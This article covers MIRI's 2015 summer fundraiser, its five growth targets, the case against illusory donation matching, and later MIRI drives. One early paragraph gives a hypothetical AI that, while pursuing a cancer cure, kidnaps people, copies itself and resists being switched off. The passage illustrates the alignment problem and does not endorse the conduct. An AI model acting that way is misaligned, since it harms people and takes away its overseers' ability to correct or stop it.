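# MIRI's 2015 summer fundraiser and its five funding targets

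## MIRI in mid-2015 and its decision to stop matching donations

From 17 July to 31 August 2015, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, held a fundraiser with five published targets. The targets ran from $250,000 to $6 million, and MIRI tied each one to a plan for how fast the organization would grow. Soares (2015), MIRI's executive director, reported that 263 donors gave about $632,000, enough to meet the first two targets.

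### The organisation and its research

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its official mission in those years was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Besides research, its work included an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012. In January 2013 it changed its name to MIRI, and that spring it announced it would do less public outreach and concentrate on mathematics.

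The mathematics concerns AI alignment, the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Soares illustrated it with a system that carries out whatever plan it predicts will soon lead to a cure for cancer. A capable enough system might find that the surest plan involves kidnapping people for experiments, copying itself and resisting anyone who tries to switch it off. This could happen without malice, because a computer does what its program specifies, and this program leaves out most of what its designers cared about. MIRI had earlier used the term "Friendly AI"; Soares recalled that Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, suggested the newer term.

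MIRI set out its technical agenda, later known as "agent foundations", in a group of papers on open problems that it released in late 2014 and early 2015. Answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, Soares described three things that researchers would have to learn: how to build a system that reliably pursues any chosen goal, how to build one that helps its makers correct its flaws, and how to build one that learns human values from data. He said that even with unlimited computing power, he would not know how to write a program that reliably pursued even a simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible.

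One item on the agenda was logical uncertainty. Someone who has not finished a long calculation may not know whether it will output 3 or 7, although the answer already follows from logic. MIRI (2016) explained that a good reasoner should still give those two outcomes probabilities that add up to no more than 1. The reasoner should also learn from patterns, so that after seeing enough digits of π it guesses that 8 and 3 turn up equally often, even without a proof. MIRI wanted a single procedure that does both.

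In March 2015 MIRI had only four full-time researchers: Yudkowsky, Benja Fallenstein, Patrick LaVictoire and Nate Soares. Then Luke Muehlhauser, executive director since late 2011, left for a research job at the charity evaluator GiveWell. Muehlhauser told supporters in the *June 2015 Newsletter* (Muehlhauser 2015) that the board had unanimously backed Soares to succeed him on 1 June. Soares had attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013, while working at Google, and had joined the staff the following April. Over the next year he wrote a dozen papers, six of them for the technical agenda. His promotion reduced the research team to three, and he named growing it as one of his top priorities.

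### Why MIRI expected to grow

In the summer of 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines more capable than people. Fewer than five people in the world then worked on alignment full-time, according to MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015). In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, brought leading AI professors and industry researchers to a conference in Puerto Rico. Soares wrote that he arrived expecting to argue that the risk was serious and found a group that largely agreed. He was writing to donors just before a fundraiser and had reason to sound cheerful, but the conference also produced documents that outsiders could check: a widely signed open letter and a list of research priorities that cited MIRI's work at length.

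It also brought in funding. On 15 January, CSER (2015), a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, reported that Elon Musk had given $10 million for a research grant programme that FLI would run. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking project of GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, recommended a further $1,186,000. On 1 July, Tegmark (2015) announced in *And the winners are…* that FLI had received almost 300 proposals and chosen 37 teams, which would share about $7 million over three years.

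MIRI's share came to $299,310. Of this, $49,310 went to AI Impacts, a separate project that studies how AI may develop and what its effects might be. The other $250,000 was for work on the technical agenda over three years, or about $83,000 a year, roughly a fifteenth of what MIRI had raised in 2014. Bensinger (2015), in *July 2015 Newsletter*, expected this money to pay for three workshops and several researcher-years of work. MIRI researchers were also to collaborate on two grants that FLI made to other people: $227,212 to Owain Evans at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, for algorithms that infer human preferences from imperfect behaviour, and $36,750 to Ramana Kumar at Cambridge, for work on self-reference in proof-checking software.

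The events of January mattered to MIRI more as a sign of future funding than as income. Shortly after the conference, MIRI's leaders concluded that money for the field would soon be easier to find, and they began preparing to expand. They scheduled six summer workshops and a fellows programme, partly to find recruits. In June Soares described MIRI as short of talent rather than money, but he thought that if the summer produced a handful of hires, MIRI would probably be short of money again by the end of the year.

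### MIRI's finances before the drive

MIRI raised $1,237,557 in 2014, according to its review of that year (MIRI, 2015). It had raised more in 2013, but only because of one donor, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, who gave $526,316 in 2013 and $104,822 in 2014. He made the 2013 gift in XRP, a digital currency, so its value to MIRI depended on the price when MIRI sold it. Excluding his gifts, MIRI raised a little over $1 million in each year. The figures in MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) cover March to February, so the comparison is rough.

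Some of MIRI's other funding had ended or was about to end. MIRI had sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, a company that runs courses on new technology, in December 2012, and the last payments from the sale arrived shortly before July 2015. The investor Peter Thiel had supported MIRI since the winter of 2005–06. The Thiel Foundation gave about $250,000 in 2014, a fifth of MIRI's contributions that year, and MIRI later recorded that Thiel ended his support in 2015. Each year, the research part of the FLI grant would replace about a third of the foundation's 2014 donation.

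None of this put MIRI in danger of closing. Charities often measure their financial position by runway, the time they could keep operating on their reserves at their current spending. Jessica Taylor was to join the research team on 1 August and another researcher on 1 September, bringing the team to five. *Targets 1 and 2* (2015) put MIRI's runway after those hires at about one year. Further growth would shorten it. With invented figures, an organisation that has $1.2 million in reserve and spends $100,000 a month can last twelve months; if it hires until it spends $150,000 a month, the same reserve lasts eight. MIRI wanted to keep a year's runway while adding people, so it needed new money.

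### How matching works, and the case against it

For several summers MIRI had raised such money through matching fundraisers. In a drive of this kind one or more large donors pledge to give a dollar for every dollar that other people give, up to a cap. The charity then tells everyone else that their gifts will count double. Whether they do depends on what the large donor would have done otherwise. Suppose that the pledge is for up to $100,000, and that a small donor is deciding whether to give $1,000:

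| Circumstances | Charity receives without the $1,000 | Charity receives with it | Added by the gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others give $59,000; the large donor keeps any unmatched money | $118,000 | $120,000 | $2,000 |
| Others give $59,000; the large donor hands over $100,000 regardless | $159,000 | $160,000 | $1,000 |
| Others give $150,000; the large donor would have kept any unmatched money | $250,000 | $251,000 | $1,000 |

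If the large donor would give the full amount anyway, the match brings in no extra money. Even if the pledge is sincere, a small donor's gift brings in no extra matching money when other donors are certain to use up the match.

GiveWell made the objection in December 2011, in *Why you shouldn’t let “donation matching” affect your giving*. Its staff knew donors planning six-figure gifts to its recommended charities who would almost certainly have agreed to call their gifts matches. The staff also expected a match to bring in more money. They declined to offer one because every such donor they could think of would give anyway, and advertising a doubled gift would have felt dishonest. They called this "illusory matching" and guessed that it was the most common kind of matching.

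GiveWell acknowledged that some matches are real. A funder may be willing to pay part of a project's cost only if others cover the rest, but the funder's share is often small, and an offer of $1 for every $9 is hard to market. A funder may also withhold money to draw other people's gifts towards a favourite charity. One reader of the post, Vipul Naik, saw no harm in this, since the funder pays in full for the influence. GiveWell replied that donors who respond to such offers teach large funders to attach conditions to money they would otherwise have given freely, so a match that brings in extra money this year may lose more later.

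Another reader, Guy Srinivasan, had put up part of the money for one of the Singularity Institute's own matching drives, and had tried to make the pledge genuine by saying he would spend any unmatched money on partying. GiveWell thought this sounded like extortion. The exchange shows how awkward it is to make a match genuine when the large donor wants the charity to have the money.

In *Does donation matching work?*, the writer Ben Kuhn (2015) reviewed academic studies and found the evidence mixed. He also surveyed about 60 people, asking what would happen to the matching money in several hypothetical drives. About two-thirds believed that none of it would reach the charity without their gifts, which Kuhn doubted was true of many matches. When he asked how they would feel on learning that a donor would have given the money regardless, 21 of 58 chose one of the two strongest options on a five-point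 scale of feeling deceived. Kuhn acknowledged that he had used a convenience sample, that the situations were hypothetical and that the last question was leading. The survey is decent evidence that people take the word "match" literally, but poor evidence of how much they would give under another arrangement.

Kuhn suggested replacing matching with a challenge campaign, in which the large donor gives the whole sum at the start and challenges the public to give as much. He suspected that matches work mainly through urgency and the example of other donors, and a challenge keeps both. Some field experiments are consistent with this. J-PAL's *Effect of Matching Ratios on Charitable Giving in the United States* summarises a 2005 trial with more than 50,000 past donors to an American charity. Offering a match raised both the number of gifts and the total, but a more generous ratio raised no more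 than a smaller one. If donors were responding to how much extra money each dollar brought in, the ratio should have mattered. At the Bavarian State Opera, according to Huck in *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match*, an appeal announcing that a major donor had already given raised nearly twice as much as an ordinary appeal. A one-for-one match drew slightly more donors, but regular donors gave less, and the total was lower than with the announcement alone.

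Matching seemed to have worked for MIRI before. In the winter of 2013, Thiel matched ordinary gifts one to one and gave three dollars for each dollar from "new large donors", people who had previously given less than $5,000 in total and now gave or pledged at least that much. The drive finished three weeks early with ten such donors, and MIRI's *Winter 2013 Fundraiser Completed!* (2013) credited the three-to-one offer. That may be right, but there was no comparison group, and MIRI also turned to technical research in 2013. About half of the larger donors who answered a later MIRI survey mentioned that change with enthusiasm.

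### What Soares chose instead

Soares announced the change on 1 July 2015 in MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers*, alongside the news of the FLI award. He acknowledged that matching was conventionally thought to make money easier to raise, that it had worked well for MIRI, that it excited donors, and that the deadline gave them a reason to act. But he also cited the doubts of GiveWell and Kuhn, and added that most of MIRI's large donors were happy to give whether or not anyone matched them. This implies that much of the money MIRI used for earlier matches would have been donated anyway, though Soares did not call the earlier drives misleading.

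His other complaint was that matching draws attention to the dealings between small and large donors and away from the projects the money would pay for. In his experience, MIRI's donors had their own views on how quickly it should grow. He proposed to tell them what MIRI would do at different levels of funding and let them decide.

MIRI took a risk by dropping a method that had worked. Its two matching drives had produced about $600,000 in 2014, nearly half of the year's contributions. About $300,000 of that came from the matching donors themselves, and if Soares was right about them, they would give most of it anyway. MIRI risked losing some of the other $300,000 or so, which came from people whom a match might have prompted to give. Thiel's departure does not obviously explain the decision, since his foundation had funded the winter match of 2014, while Jaan Tallinn, Edwin Evans and Rick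 Schwall had funded the summer one.

The new format kept the deadline. Soares said on the Effective Altruism Forum that the donors who would normally have put up matching funds gave to the drive directly, so their gifts counted towards the targets like anyone else's. MIRI still counted money from employers who match their staff's donations. GiveWell had never objected to such schemes when employees may choose any charity, since the employee then decides where the employer's money goes.

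## The five targets and the growth plan attached to each

MIRI opened the drive with three full-time researchers and two more due to start by September. Each target was a running total, so reaching $500,000 would pay for the $250,000 plan too. MIRI (2015) announced all five plans at the launch:

| Total raised | MIRI's name for the target | Research team | Other plans | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
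| $250,000 | Continued growth | 6 to 8 | Current workshops, papers and conferences continue | 12 months |
| $500,000 | Accelerated growth | About 10 | One or two type theorists; a visiting scholar programme | 12 months |
| $1.5 million | Taking MIRI to the next level | As many as MIRI could sustainably add | A "research steward" to recruit mathematicians; competitive pay | 12 months, perhaps a little more |
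| $3 million | Bolstering our fundamentals | No number | Experiments in running a research team; conferences and retreats; programming tournaments; better equipment and online resources | Longer than 12 months |
| $6 million | A new MIRI | One or more extra teams | Research outside the existing technical agenda | Not stated |

MIRI (2015) set targets of $150,000, $450,000, $1 million and $6 million for its December 2015 fundraiser. The summer fundraiser had no $1 million target.

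Money raised beyond one target but short of the next would still have funded part of the next target's plans. According to MIRI's *Target 3*, a total of $750,000 would have paid for some, but not all, of the $1.5 million plans.

### Hiring up to ten researchers

On 11 June, five weeks before the drive, Soares answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can with their money and time. In that session, *I am Nate Soares, AMA!* (2015), he forecast that MIRI would soon be short of money rather than recruits. Besides Jessica Taylor, MIRI had "another researcher or two" far along in its hiring process, and it hoped to find more through the July fellows programme, which it ran with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills.

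The $250,000 target followed from that forecast. Reaching it would let MIRI hire the best one to three people it found that summer. Soares had complained in June that three researchers were running workshops, assessing recruits and attending conferences while also trying to do research, write it up and publish it. A larger team would give each researcher longer stretches of uninterrupted work.

At $500,000 the team would grow to about ten people, which MIRI thought was the most it could reach in the near term without a major increase in recruiting. More money would not help much beyond that point unless MIRI also changed how it found people, which it proposed to do at $1.5 million.

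In *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser*, Soares (2015) warned that without more funding MIRI would "soon be unable to hire more researchers". MIRI could already pay five researchers and keep a year's reserves, so the warning makes sense only because it had decided not to let its runway fall below twelve months. Under that rule, hiring a researcher required larger reserves as well as a salary.

The invented organisation from the previous section spends $1.2 million a year and holds $1.2 million in reserve. If its usual donations cover that spending and it hires a researcher who costs $100,000 a year, its yearly spending rises to $1.3 million and the reserve lasts about eleven months. To get back to twelve, it must add $100,000 to the reserve as well as paying the researcher. The hire therefore takes $200,000 of new money in the first year and $100,000 in each later year. If the organisation kept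 two years of spending in reserve instead of one, the hire would take $300,000 in the first year.

At these invented prices, $250,000 would cover one researcher with a little left over. MIRI's upper figure of three must have assumed cheaper researchers or help from other income, such as the winter drive, but MIRI gave no calculation alongside the targets. It explained more in later drives. MIRI (2017) estimated how fast it could grow with an eighteen-month runway, and assumed that the drive would bring in about a third of its contributions up to the start of 2019, excluding Open Philanthropy's support. MIRI (2025) gave its full calculation. It expected to spend $8 million in 2026, wanted two years' reserves, or $16 million, and expected to have $10 million, so it asked for $6 million, the same amount it had attached to "a new MIRI" in 2015.

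### Type theorists and visiting scholars

The $500,000 plan included a project MIRI called "Type theory in type theory". In many programming languages, every piece of data has a type, such as number or text, and a checker rejects a program that tries to add a number to a name. Type theory, a field between mathematics and computer science, studies much richer types. In a language such as Agda, a type can specify that a program takes any list and returns the same items in sorted order. If a program passes the check for that type, that proves it sorts correctly.

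MIRI wanted to write programs that could run this kind of check on other programs in the same language. To do that in Agda, someone would first have to define, inside Agda, what counts as a valid Agda program. MIRI knew of promising first steps but of nobody who had completed the definition, and it proposed hiring one or two specialists to work on such tools full-time.

The connection with AI alignment is self-reference. An AI system that replaces part of its own software has to judge whether the replacement is safe, and the replacement may be more capable than the part that judges it. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system that can express basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so a checker cannot simply prove its own reliability and apply that proof to its replacement. MIRI had been studying the problem with equations on whiteboards, and the new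 tools would have let it experiment with working code.

MIRI also expected the tools to be useful to people with no interest in AI. Its example was a secure operating system with a component that verifies other software. That component might verify that it was safe to replace itself with a more powerful verifier. The project would also have brought MIRI into contact with type theorists, who already knew much about writing highly reliable programs. At least one donor gave $540 on the discussion site LessWrong expressly so that MIRI could reach "the type-theory goal".

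The visiting scholar programme was more conventional. MIRI would pay professors' salaries for a summer while they worked at MIRI on problems of shared interest. A few graduate students and postdoctoral researchers would come too. MIRI hoped to expand this one day into direct support for academics who spent part of their time on alignment, but said this would take much more money and time than the $500,000 plan allowed.

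### Recruiting people who had never heard of MIRI

Until 2015 MIRI had mostly waited for recruits to find it. It published ideas online, sorted through the people who got in touch and built relationships with the strongest. If the fundraiser reached $1.5 million, MIRI would start looking for mathematicians and computer scientists who had not heard of it.

MIRI gave five uses for the money. The most distinctive was hiring recruiters, including a research steward with enough technical ability to interest rising mathematicians and AI researchers in the work. The recruiters would also run seminars at Berkeley and speak to graduating classes at places like MIT and Stanford. Soares had mentioned a similar job in June, and thought it would require somewhat less technical ability than making new discoveries.

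MIRI also wanted enough money in hand to be sure it could hire the people it found and pay them for years. It wanted to raise salaries, because it had lost candidates who hoped to support a family on one income or who felt pressure to earn as much as their peers. Since many of these candidates could choose a secure academic career instead, it also wanted larger offices, better benefits and slightly longer reserves. Finally, it wanted to fund administrative projects: mapping where research talent comes from and goes, trying different kinds of talks and seminars, and improving its branding.

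Much of this plan aimed to make MIRI's job offers credible. A young mathematician with a chance of a permanent university post would reasonably doubt that a small charity could still pay a salary in three years, and only a large reserve could remove that doubt. But MIRI did not say how much each use of the money would cost or how many researchers it would add, so donors had less information than they did for the first two targets. MIRI also had not shown that it could recruit people who weren't already interested in its work. It could offer important problems, easy early discoveries, no teaching and no pressure to publish, but most of the people who had accepted such offers so far were already interested when they came to MIRI.

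MIRI expected that most of the people it met this way would not suit its own vacancies. It planned to direct many of them to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford or to CSER at Cambridge.

### The $3 million and $6 million plans

MIRI published thirteen explanatory posts for the drive. Two of them set out the first three targets in detail, but the two most expensive targets got only a paragraph each in the launch announcement. This is understandable, since $3 million was more than twice what MIRI had raised in all of 2014.

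The $3 million plan was partly about how to organise researchers. Soares had said in June that he wanted to experiment with the team's structure, because MIRI had a freedom to do so that university departments lack. The programming tournaments would have spread interest in particular open problems. Larger reserves could easily have taken up much of the money, since each extra six months of runway costs $1 million for an organisation that spends $2 million a year.

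MIRI described the $6 million plan in two ways. On its own blog, it wrote of "forking the research team into multiple groups" that would approach alignment from very different angles. Soares's LessWrong post, *MIRI's 2015 Summer Fundraiser!* (So8res, 2015), proposed only to begin building one new team that would work in parallel with the existing one, as did the version on the Effective Altruism Forum. A donor would have had trouble telling whether $6 million would fund one extra team or several.

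Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor who had long written about AI risk, asked Soares to describe the second approach. Soares replied that MIRI had several promising candidates but had not chosen one. One possibility was a new direct attack on the technical problems, such as Paul Christiano's idea of reducing alignment to predicting human behaviour reliably. Another was to pick projects that would excite working AI or computer security professionals and so build stronger links with universities. He ruled out whole-brain emulation (copying a human brain in software) because it was outside MIRI's remit, though he considered it important. He said a fuller answer would probably appear in a blog post later in the drive, but none of the thirteen posts was about the second team.

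He also asked what Wei Dai would choose. Wei Dai thought the first systems to match people's general abilities would probably be artificial neural networks, which learn from data through layers of simple connected units. Several teams with FLI grants were already working on making these networks safer or teaching machines human values. According to Wei Dai, nobody was asking what would happen once a network became very powerful and its values differed slightly from ours. Wei Dai wanted a team to work on that, and on how to teach a network to reason well about philosophy.

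The exchange makes the $6 million target look like an invitation to a very large donor to start a conversation. Soares had been just as undecided in June, when he said that once the first team was running smoothly, MIRI might either enlarge it or start a second, and left the choice to "future-Nate". In the same session, he argued in reply to a sceptic that if any single group is unlikely to solve alignment, donors should fund several. That argument supports a second team, but not necessarily one inside MIRI.

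### The case for giving in 2015

The targets set out what donations would fund. In *Why Now Matters*, published on 20 July, MIRI's Soares addressed why it needed the money that summer. He wrote that he would very likely take $10 million that day over $20 million in five years. Money has to grow by about 15% a year to double in five years. At 7% a year, a donor's $10 million would grow to about $14 million, so if Soares was right, waiting to give would have been a clear mistake.

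He gave two reasons. First, large funders might enter the field within five years, which would make each later donation matter less. He pointed to signs that the US National Science Foundation might fund AI safety research, and to money Stuart Russell had received from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Second, the field had not yet settled its questions and methods. Researchers who arrived early could influence both, and MIRI might miss that chance if it waited until 2018 to start expanding. He feared that the new interest would go entirely into short-term problems such as the safety of drones and driverless cars.

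That December, Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had recently joined MIRI, warned in *MIRI needs funding to scale with other AI safety programs* (Critch, 2015) that new safety money might pay for research that would have happened anyway. He observed that academics usually decide what to study first and then adapt the description to suit a grant programme. He thought MIRI was unusual in looking for flaws in proposed solutions and for problems that nobody had yet noticed, and he wanted it to grow quickly enough to influence how others spent the money. Critch was arguing for his own employer, but his worry about grants applies to any field that suddenly becomes fashionable.

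Readers on LessWrong pressed MIRI on how urgently it needed money. One asked whether MIRI had enough to run and to grow, and needed more only to grow even faster. A MIRI staff member replied that Soares had not used the word "need" but that the summary was otherwise right. MIRI would have kept running and grown a little without the fundraiser, so the case for giving rested on the value of faster growth.

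Others wondered whether small gifts still mattered. In an exchange from the June session, which also appears in *Nate Soares is answering questions about MIRI at the EA Forum*, Joshua Fox suggested that Elon Musk's $10 million had reduced their value. He asked how MIRI would keep its supporters, and whether it might instead become a research institute funded by a few big donors. Soares answered that ten people giving at the level of four committed donors he named would together match the Thiel Foundation's yearly support. The foundation had given about $250,000 in 2014, so he had in mind people who gave around $25,000 a year, much more than most people can spare. He added, more convincingly, that MIRI could not yet rely on large grants alone. The FLI award, when it came, covered only a small part of its costs.

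His forecast about funding turned out well. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, followed in 2017 by $3.75 million over three years. In April 2020, just inside the five years, MIRI (2020) announced a further $7.7 million over two years. With the rest of an earlier grant, this came to $4.38 million a year, or about 60% of MIRI's expected budget. The money came from a private funder already active in the field, not from the government agencies Soares had mentioned. MIRI had also moved a long way towards the arrangement Fox described.

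The claim that early growth was worth more is harder to check, because it depends on whether MIRI's research was worth expanding. To assess this before its 2016 grant, Open Philanthropy had its technical advisers and eight outside academics review MIRI's recent work, and one staff member spent about 100 hours studying the agenda. It tentatively concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that MIRI's agenda was less promising than other research Open Philanthropy might fund. The advisers thought the work especially unlikely to help if very powerful AI came from deep learning, the training of large neural networks, within twenty years. For these reasons Open Philanthropy decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers.

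The review was not conclusive. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress, and Open Philanthropy later gave it far more money. Still, the review exposes a gap in Soares's argument. Three years' delay could have set the field back considerably if the agenda was sound, but if it was not, a larger MIRI in 2015 would have drawn talented people into less useful work when those people had the most influence over what others did.

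One small donor had already written on LessWrong that they had given $100 the week before and were considering more, but did not feel able to judge MIRI's research. The donor added that it would be easier to give with confidence once mainstream AI researchers had embraced MIRI, but that the money would do less good by then. Anyone who waited a year could have read Open Philanthropy's review before deciding. Soares was asking donors to commit without that kind of evidence, arguing that it would arrive too late to be useful.

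## What donors gave, compared with MIRI's other fundraisers

The drive met its first target, $250,000, in two weeks. On 7 August 2015 MIRI told supporters that it had reached that target a week earlier and had passed $400,000 that day. Giving then slowed. Donations reached $500,000 with about a week left, and MIRI (2015) put the total at $543,373 on the morning of 31 August, the last day. MIRI's *Our summer fundraising drive is complete!* gives the final total as $631,957 from 263 donors.

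MIRI raised almost $89,000, about a seventh of the total, between the fundraiser's last morning and the announcement on 1 September. Its earlier fundraisers had also relied on donations made near the deadline. In August 2013, MIRI was $555 short of its goal at 8:45 on the final evening, and eight minutes later Benjamin Hoffman gave exactly that amount, according to MIRI's *2013 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2013).

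Later in September, MIRI (2015) reported a slightly different total of $629,123 from 258 donors, and MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) reported $632,011. The totals differ by less than half of one per cent. MIRI had warned on 1 September that gifts begun before the deadline might still arrive, and it explained in the review that staff often make small corrections to the donation records. Most of MIRI's fundraisers have several slightly different reported totals.

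Donors gave an average of about $2,400 each. The total passed the second target by about $132,000, which MIRI put towards the third. It was 42% of the $1.5 million third target and less than 11% of the $6 million target.

### Who gave

Some donors announced their gifts on LessWrong. When MIRI surveyed people who had given more than $3,000 in 2013, 21 of about 35 respondents had first come across it through Yudkowsky's posts on LessWrong or an earlier blog, Overcoming Bias.

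The gifts in MIRI's 2015 thread ranged from $10 to $25,000. An employer added $6,000 to the largest gift, and the combined $31,000 made up about 5% of the drive. Another donor gave $5,000 in addition to their regular $1,000 a month. When asked where the money came from, this donor mentioned a fairly well-paid job, a low cost of living and cheap hobbies. Muehlhauser, who had just left MIRI, gave $300. Another donor tried to use up the odd balances on several gift cards, but the donation form accepted only whole dollars, so they gave a round sum from an ordinary account.

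MIRI gave much of the credit to donors between these extremes, reporting that December that many more people had given between $5,000 and $50,000 than in past drives. Twenty gifts of $10,000 would have supplied nearly a third of the summer total. According to MIRI's full-year figures, the share of contributions from what it classed as large funders also rose, from 26% in 2014 to 31% in 2015. The number of first-time donors fell, but 2014 had been unusual because a campaign called Silicon Valley Gives brought in many small gifts.

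One LessWrong user, DeevGrape, brought matching back on a small scale. Having already given about $15,000, DeevGrape offered to match the next five gifts of exactly $1,001, an amount that made the qualifying gifts easy to spot. To reassure sceptics of matching, DeevGrape said they were unlikely to donate the money any time soon otherwise. Five donors accepted, bringing in $10,010 including the match. If DeevGrape was sincere, MIRI would otherwise have had to wait for half of that money.

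### MIRI's other drives

| Drive | Format | Target | Raised | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2012 | Match | $230,000 with match | $230,000 with match | Not stated |
| Summer 2013 | One-to-one match up to $200,000 | $400,000 with match | $400,000 with match | "Dozens" |
| Summer 2014 | One-to-one match up to $200,000 | $400,000 with match | Just over $400,000 with match | 116 |
| Summer 2015 | Five targets | $250,000 to $6 million | $631,957 | 263 |
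| December 2015 | Four targets; a late outside match | $150,000 to $6 million | $351,298 | 175 |
| Autumn 2016 | Three targets | $750,000 to $1.25 million | $589,248 | 251 |
| December 2017 | Three targets; an outside match | $625,000 to $1.25 million | $2,504,625, including a $300,000 match | 358 |
| Late 2018 | Two targets; several outside matches | $500,000 and $1.2 million | $951,817, about 37% of it matching money | 348 |
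| December 2019 | One target; an outside match | $1 million | $601,120 | More than 259 |
| December 2025 | Match on the first $1.6 million | $6 million | $1,802,437 plus a $1.6 million match | About 350 |

The totals for 2013 and 2014 include the matching money. MIRI's *2013 Summer Matching Challenge* (2013) named Jaan Tallinn, Loren Merritt, Rick Schwall and Alexei Andreev as supporters who had pledged a total of $200,000. *2014 Summer Matching Challenge* (2014) listed three who had pledged the same total. Other donors together therefore gave about $200,000 each summer. MIRI had also counted matching money in the $230,000 reported in *2012 Winter Matching Challenge a Success!* (2013), after meeting a goal of $115,000.

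MIRI's record 2015 total was nearly 60% higher than the 2014 total, which *2014 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2014) puts at just over $400,000, including matching funds. The matching funds belong in the comparison because the 2015 total includes gifts from people who would once have provided the match. Counting only the $200,000 that ordinary donors gave in 2014 would make it seem that MIRI's takings had tripled.

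MIRI's fundraiser that December also had several targets. *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016) reported that it raised $351,298, compared with an average of $250,000 for MIRI's winter drives over the previous five years. MIRI had announced no matching, but partway through the drive, a poker player known as Ferruell offered to match up to $50,000. He made the offer through Raising for Effective Giving (REG), a group that raises money for charity among poker players.

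In 2016 MIRI replaced its summer and winter drives with a single one in the autumn. At the launch, MIRI warned that a few regular donors were giving less than usual. The drive ended about $160,000 short of its lowest target, although donors nearly doubled the total in the final week. MIRI's best guess, in its *Post-fundraiser update* (2016), was that more people than expected were waiting until the end of the year to decide. This proved reasonably accurate, since later gifts had closed the gap by 22 December.

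The next drive raised four times as much. According to MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018), two-thirds of the money came in cryptocurrency, which had risen sharply in price during 2017. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave $763,970, more than the 2015 summer drive raised in total. The 42 people who gave between $5,000 and $50,000 contributed $631,595, within $400 of what all 263 donors gave in the 2015 summer drive. Three poker players matched another $300,000.

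By 2018 MIRI was seeking matching funds, and parts of its *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) read like a guide to getting them. On the Tuesday after Thanksgiving, Facebook and PayPal offered $7 million to match gifts to any participating charity, starting at 5 a.m. Eastern time. The money ran out in the sixteenth second, by which time 11 MIRI supporters had made 20 donations totaling $40,072. Another matching scheme, run by the cryptocurrency company WeTrust, gave extra weight to the number of donors, and MIRI's supporters secured more than 91% of the pool for it.

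These matches avoided the objection that had troubled Soares in 2015. The sponsors were not MIRI's regular donors, and if MIRI's supporters had donated too late that morning, Facebook's money would have gone to other charities. The matches were therefore extra money for MIRI, but the total for all charities did not depend on whose donors gave first, because Facebook and PayPal would have paid out the same $7 million.

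### The 2025 drive

After 2019, MIRI ran no fundraiser for six years because large gifts in 2020 and 2021 gave it enough reserves. By its next fundraiser, in December 2025, it had mostly stopped technical research and was trying to persuade the public and governments to halt the race to build AI systems more capable than people. MIRI (2025) asked for $6 million to fill its two-year reserve and allow modest hiring, rather than to become the "new MIRI" it had proposed in 2015.

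MIRI again had a matching grant for its 2025 fundraiser. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, offered $1.6 million on condition that donors gave as much. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1,802,437. The grant brought the total to $3.4 million, or 57% of the target. More than half the donors were new, but they gave only 38% of the donated money.

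For most of the month, donors had no guarantee that the full grant would be claimed. According to MIRI's final accounts, they had given about $1.22 million before 31 December, which left some $380,000 of the grant unclaimed that morning. They gave another $582,427 that day, bringing the total to about $200,000 more than the condition required. No small gift therefore proved decisive, but nobody could have known that in advance.

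MIRI called its 2025 fundraiser its largest ever, which is true only if matching money is counted. Without it, donors gave about $1.8 million, compared with about $2.2 million in 2017. Two gifts after the 2025 drive transformed MIRI's finances. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the $6 million goal, and soon after, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Together they gave about seven times as much as the roughly 350 people who had donated during the drive.

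### Whether the new format caused the record

In its review of 2015, MIRI judged its experiments with several targets and no matching successful. That is understandable, since the summer drive had beaten the previous record by more than $200,000, but it is hard to say how much of that money came in because of the format.

The surge of interest in AI risk that followed Bostrom's book and Musk's gift is the most obvious alternative explanation for the record, and a matching drive held in July 2015 might well have set one too. By the time of the drive, three of the main AI conferences had also announced their first workshops or discussions on safety and ethics. One donor, who gave $200, mentioned the past year's developments as a reason for optimism.

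The donors who would previously have supplied the match gave directly in 2015. If they gave $200,000, as in the two previous summers, everyone else gave about $432,000, more than twice as much as in 2014. But if they gave $400,000, everyone else gave about $232,000, barely more than in 2014. The published total is consistent with either amount. The increase in the number of donors, from 116 to 263, makes the first more likely, as does MIRI's remark about gifts of $5,000 to $50,000.

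Some donors may also have given in the summer what they would otherwise have given at another time of year. MIRI's contributions for the whole of 2015 grew by 28%, about half as fast as the summer drive. This is weak evidence, since the loss of Thiel's support held the annual total down, but it would be surprising if nobody had given early to help meet a target.

Luck may also have helped the summer drive break the record. MIRI tried to explain a disappointing year in *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020), and observed that one to four large donors strongly affect the result of each drive, and that many of them give once or only occasionally. In 2015 an anonymous supporter gave $219,000, roughly the margin by which the summer drive broke the record. That gift may or may not have arrived during the drive, but one gift of that size could have decided whether the drive broke the record.

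The 2016 drive used the same format and raised slightly less, even though it replaced two drives that had together raised about $960,000. If publishing several targets reliably increased donations, the 2016 drive should have raised more. This comparison isn't conclusive either, because many donors seem to have waited until December.

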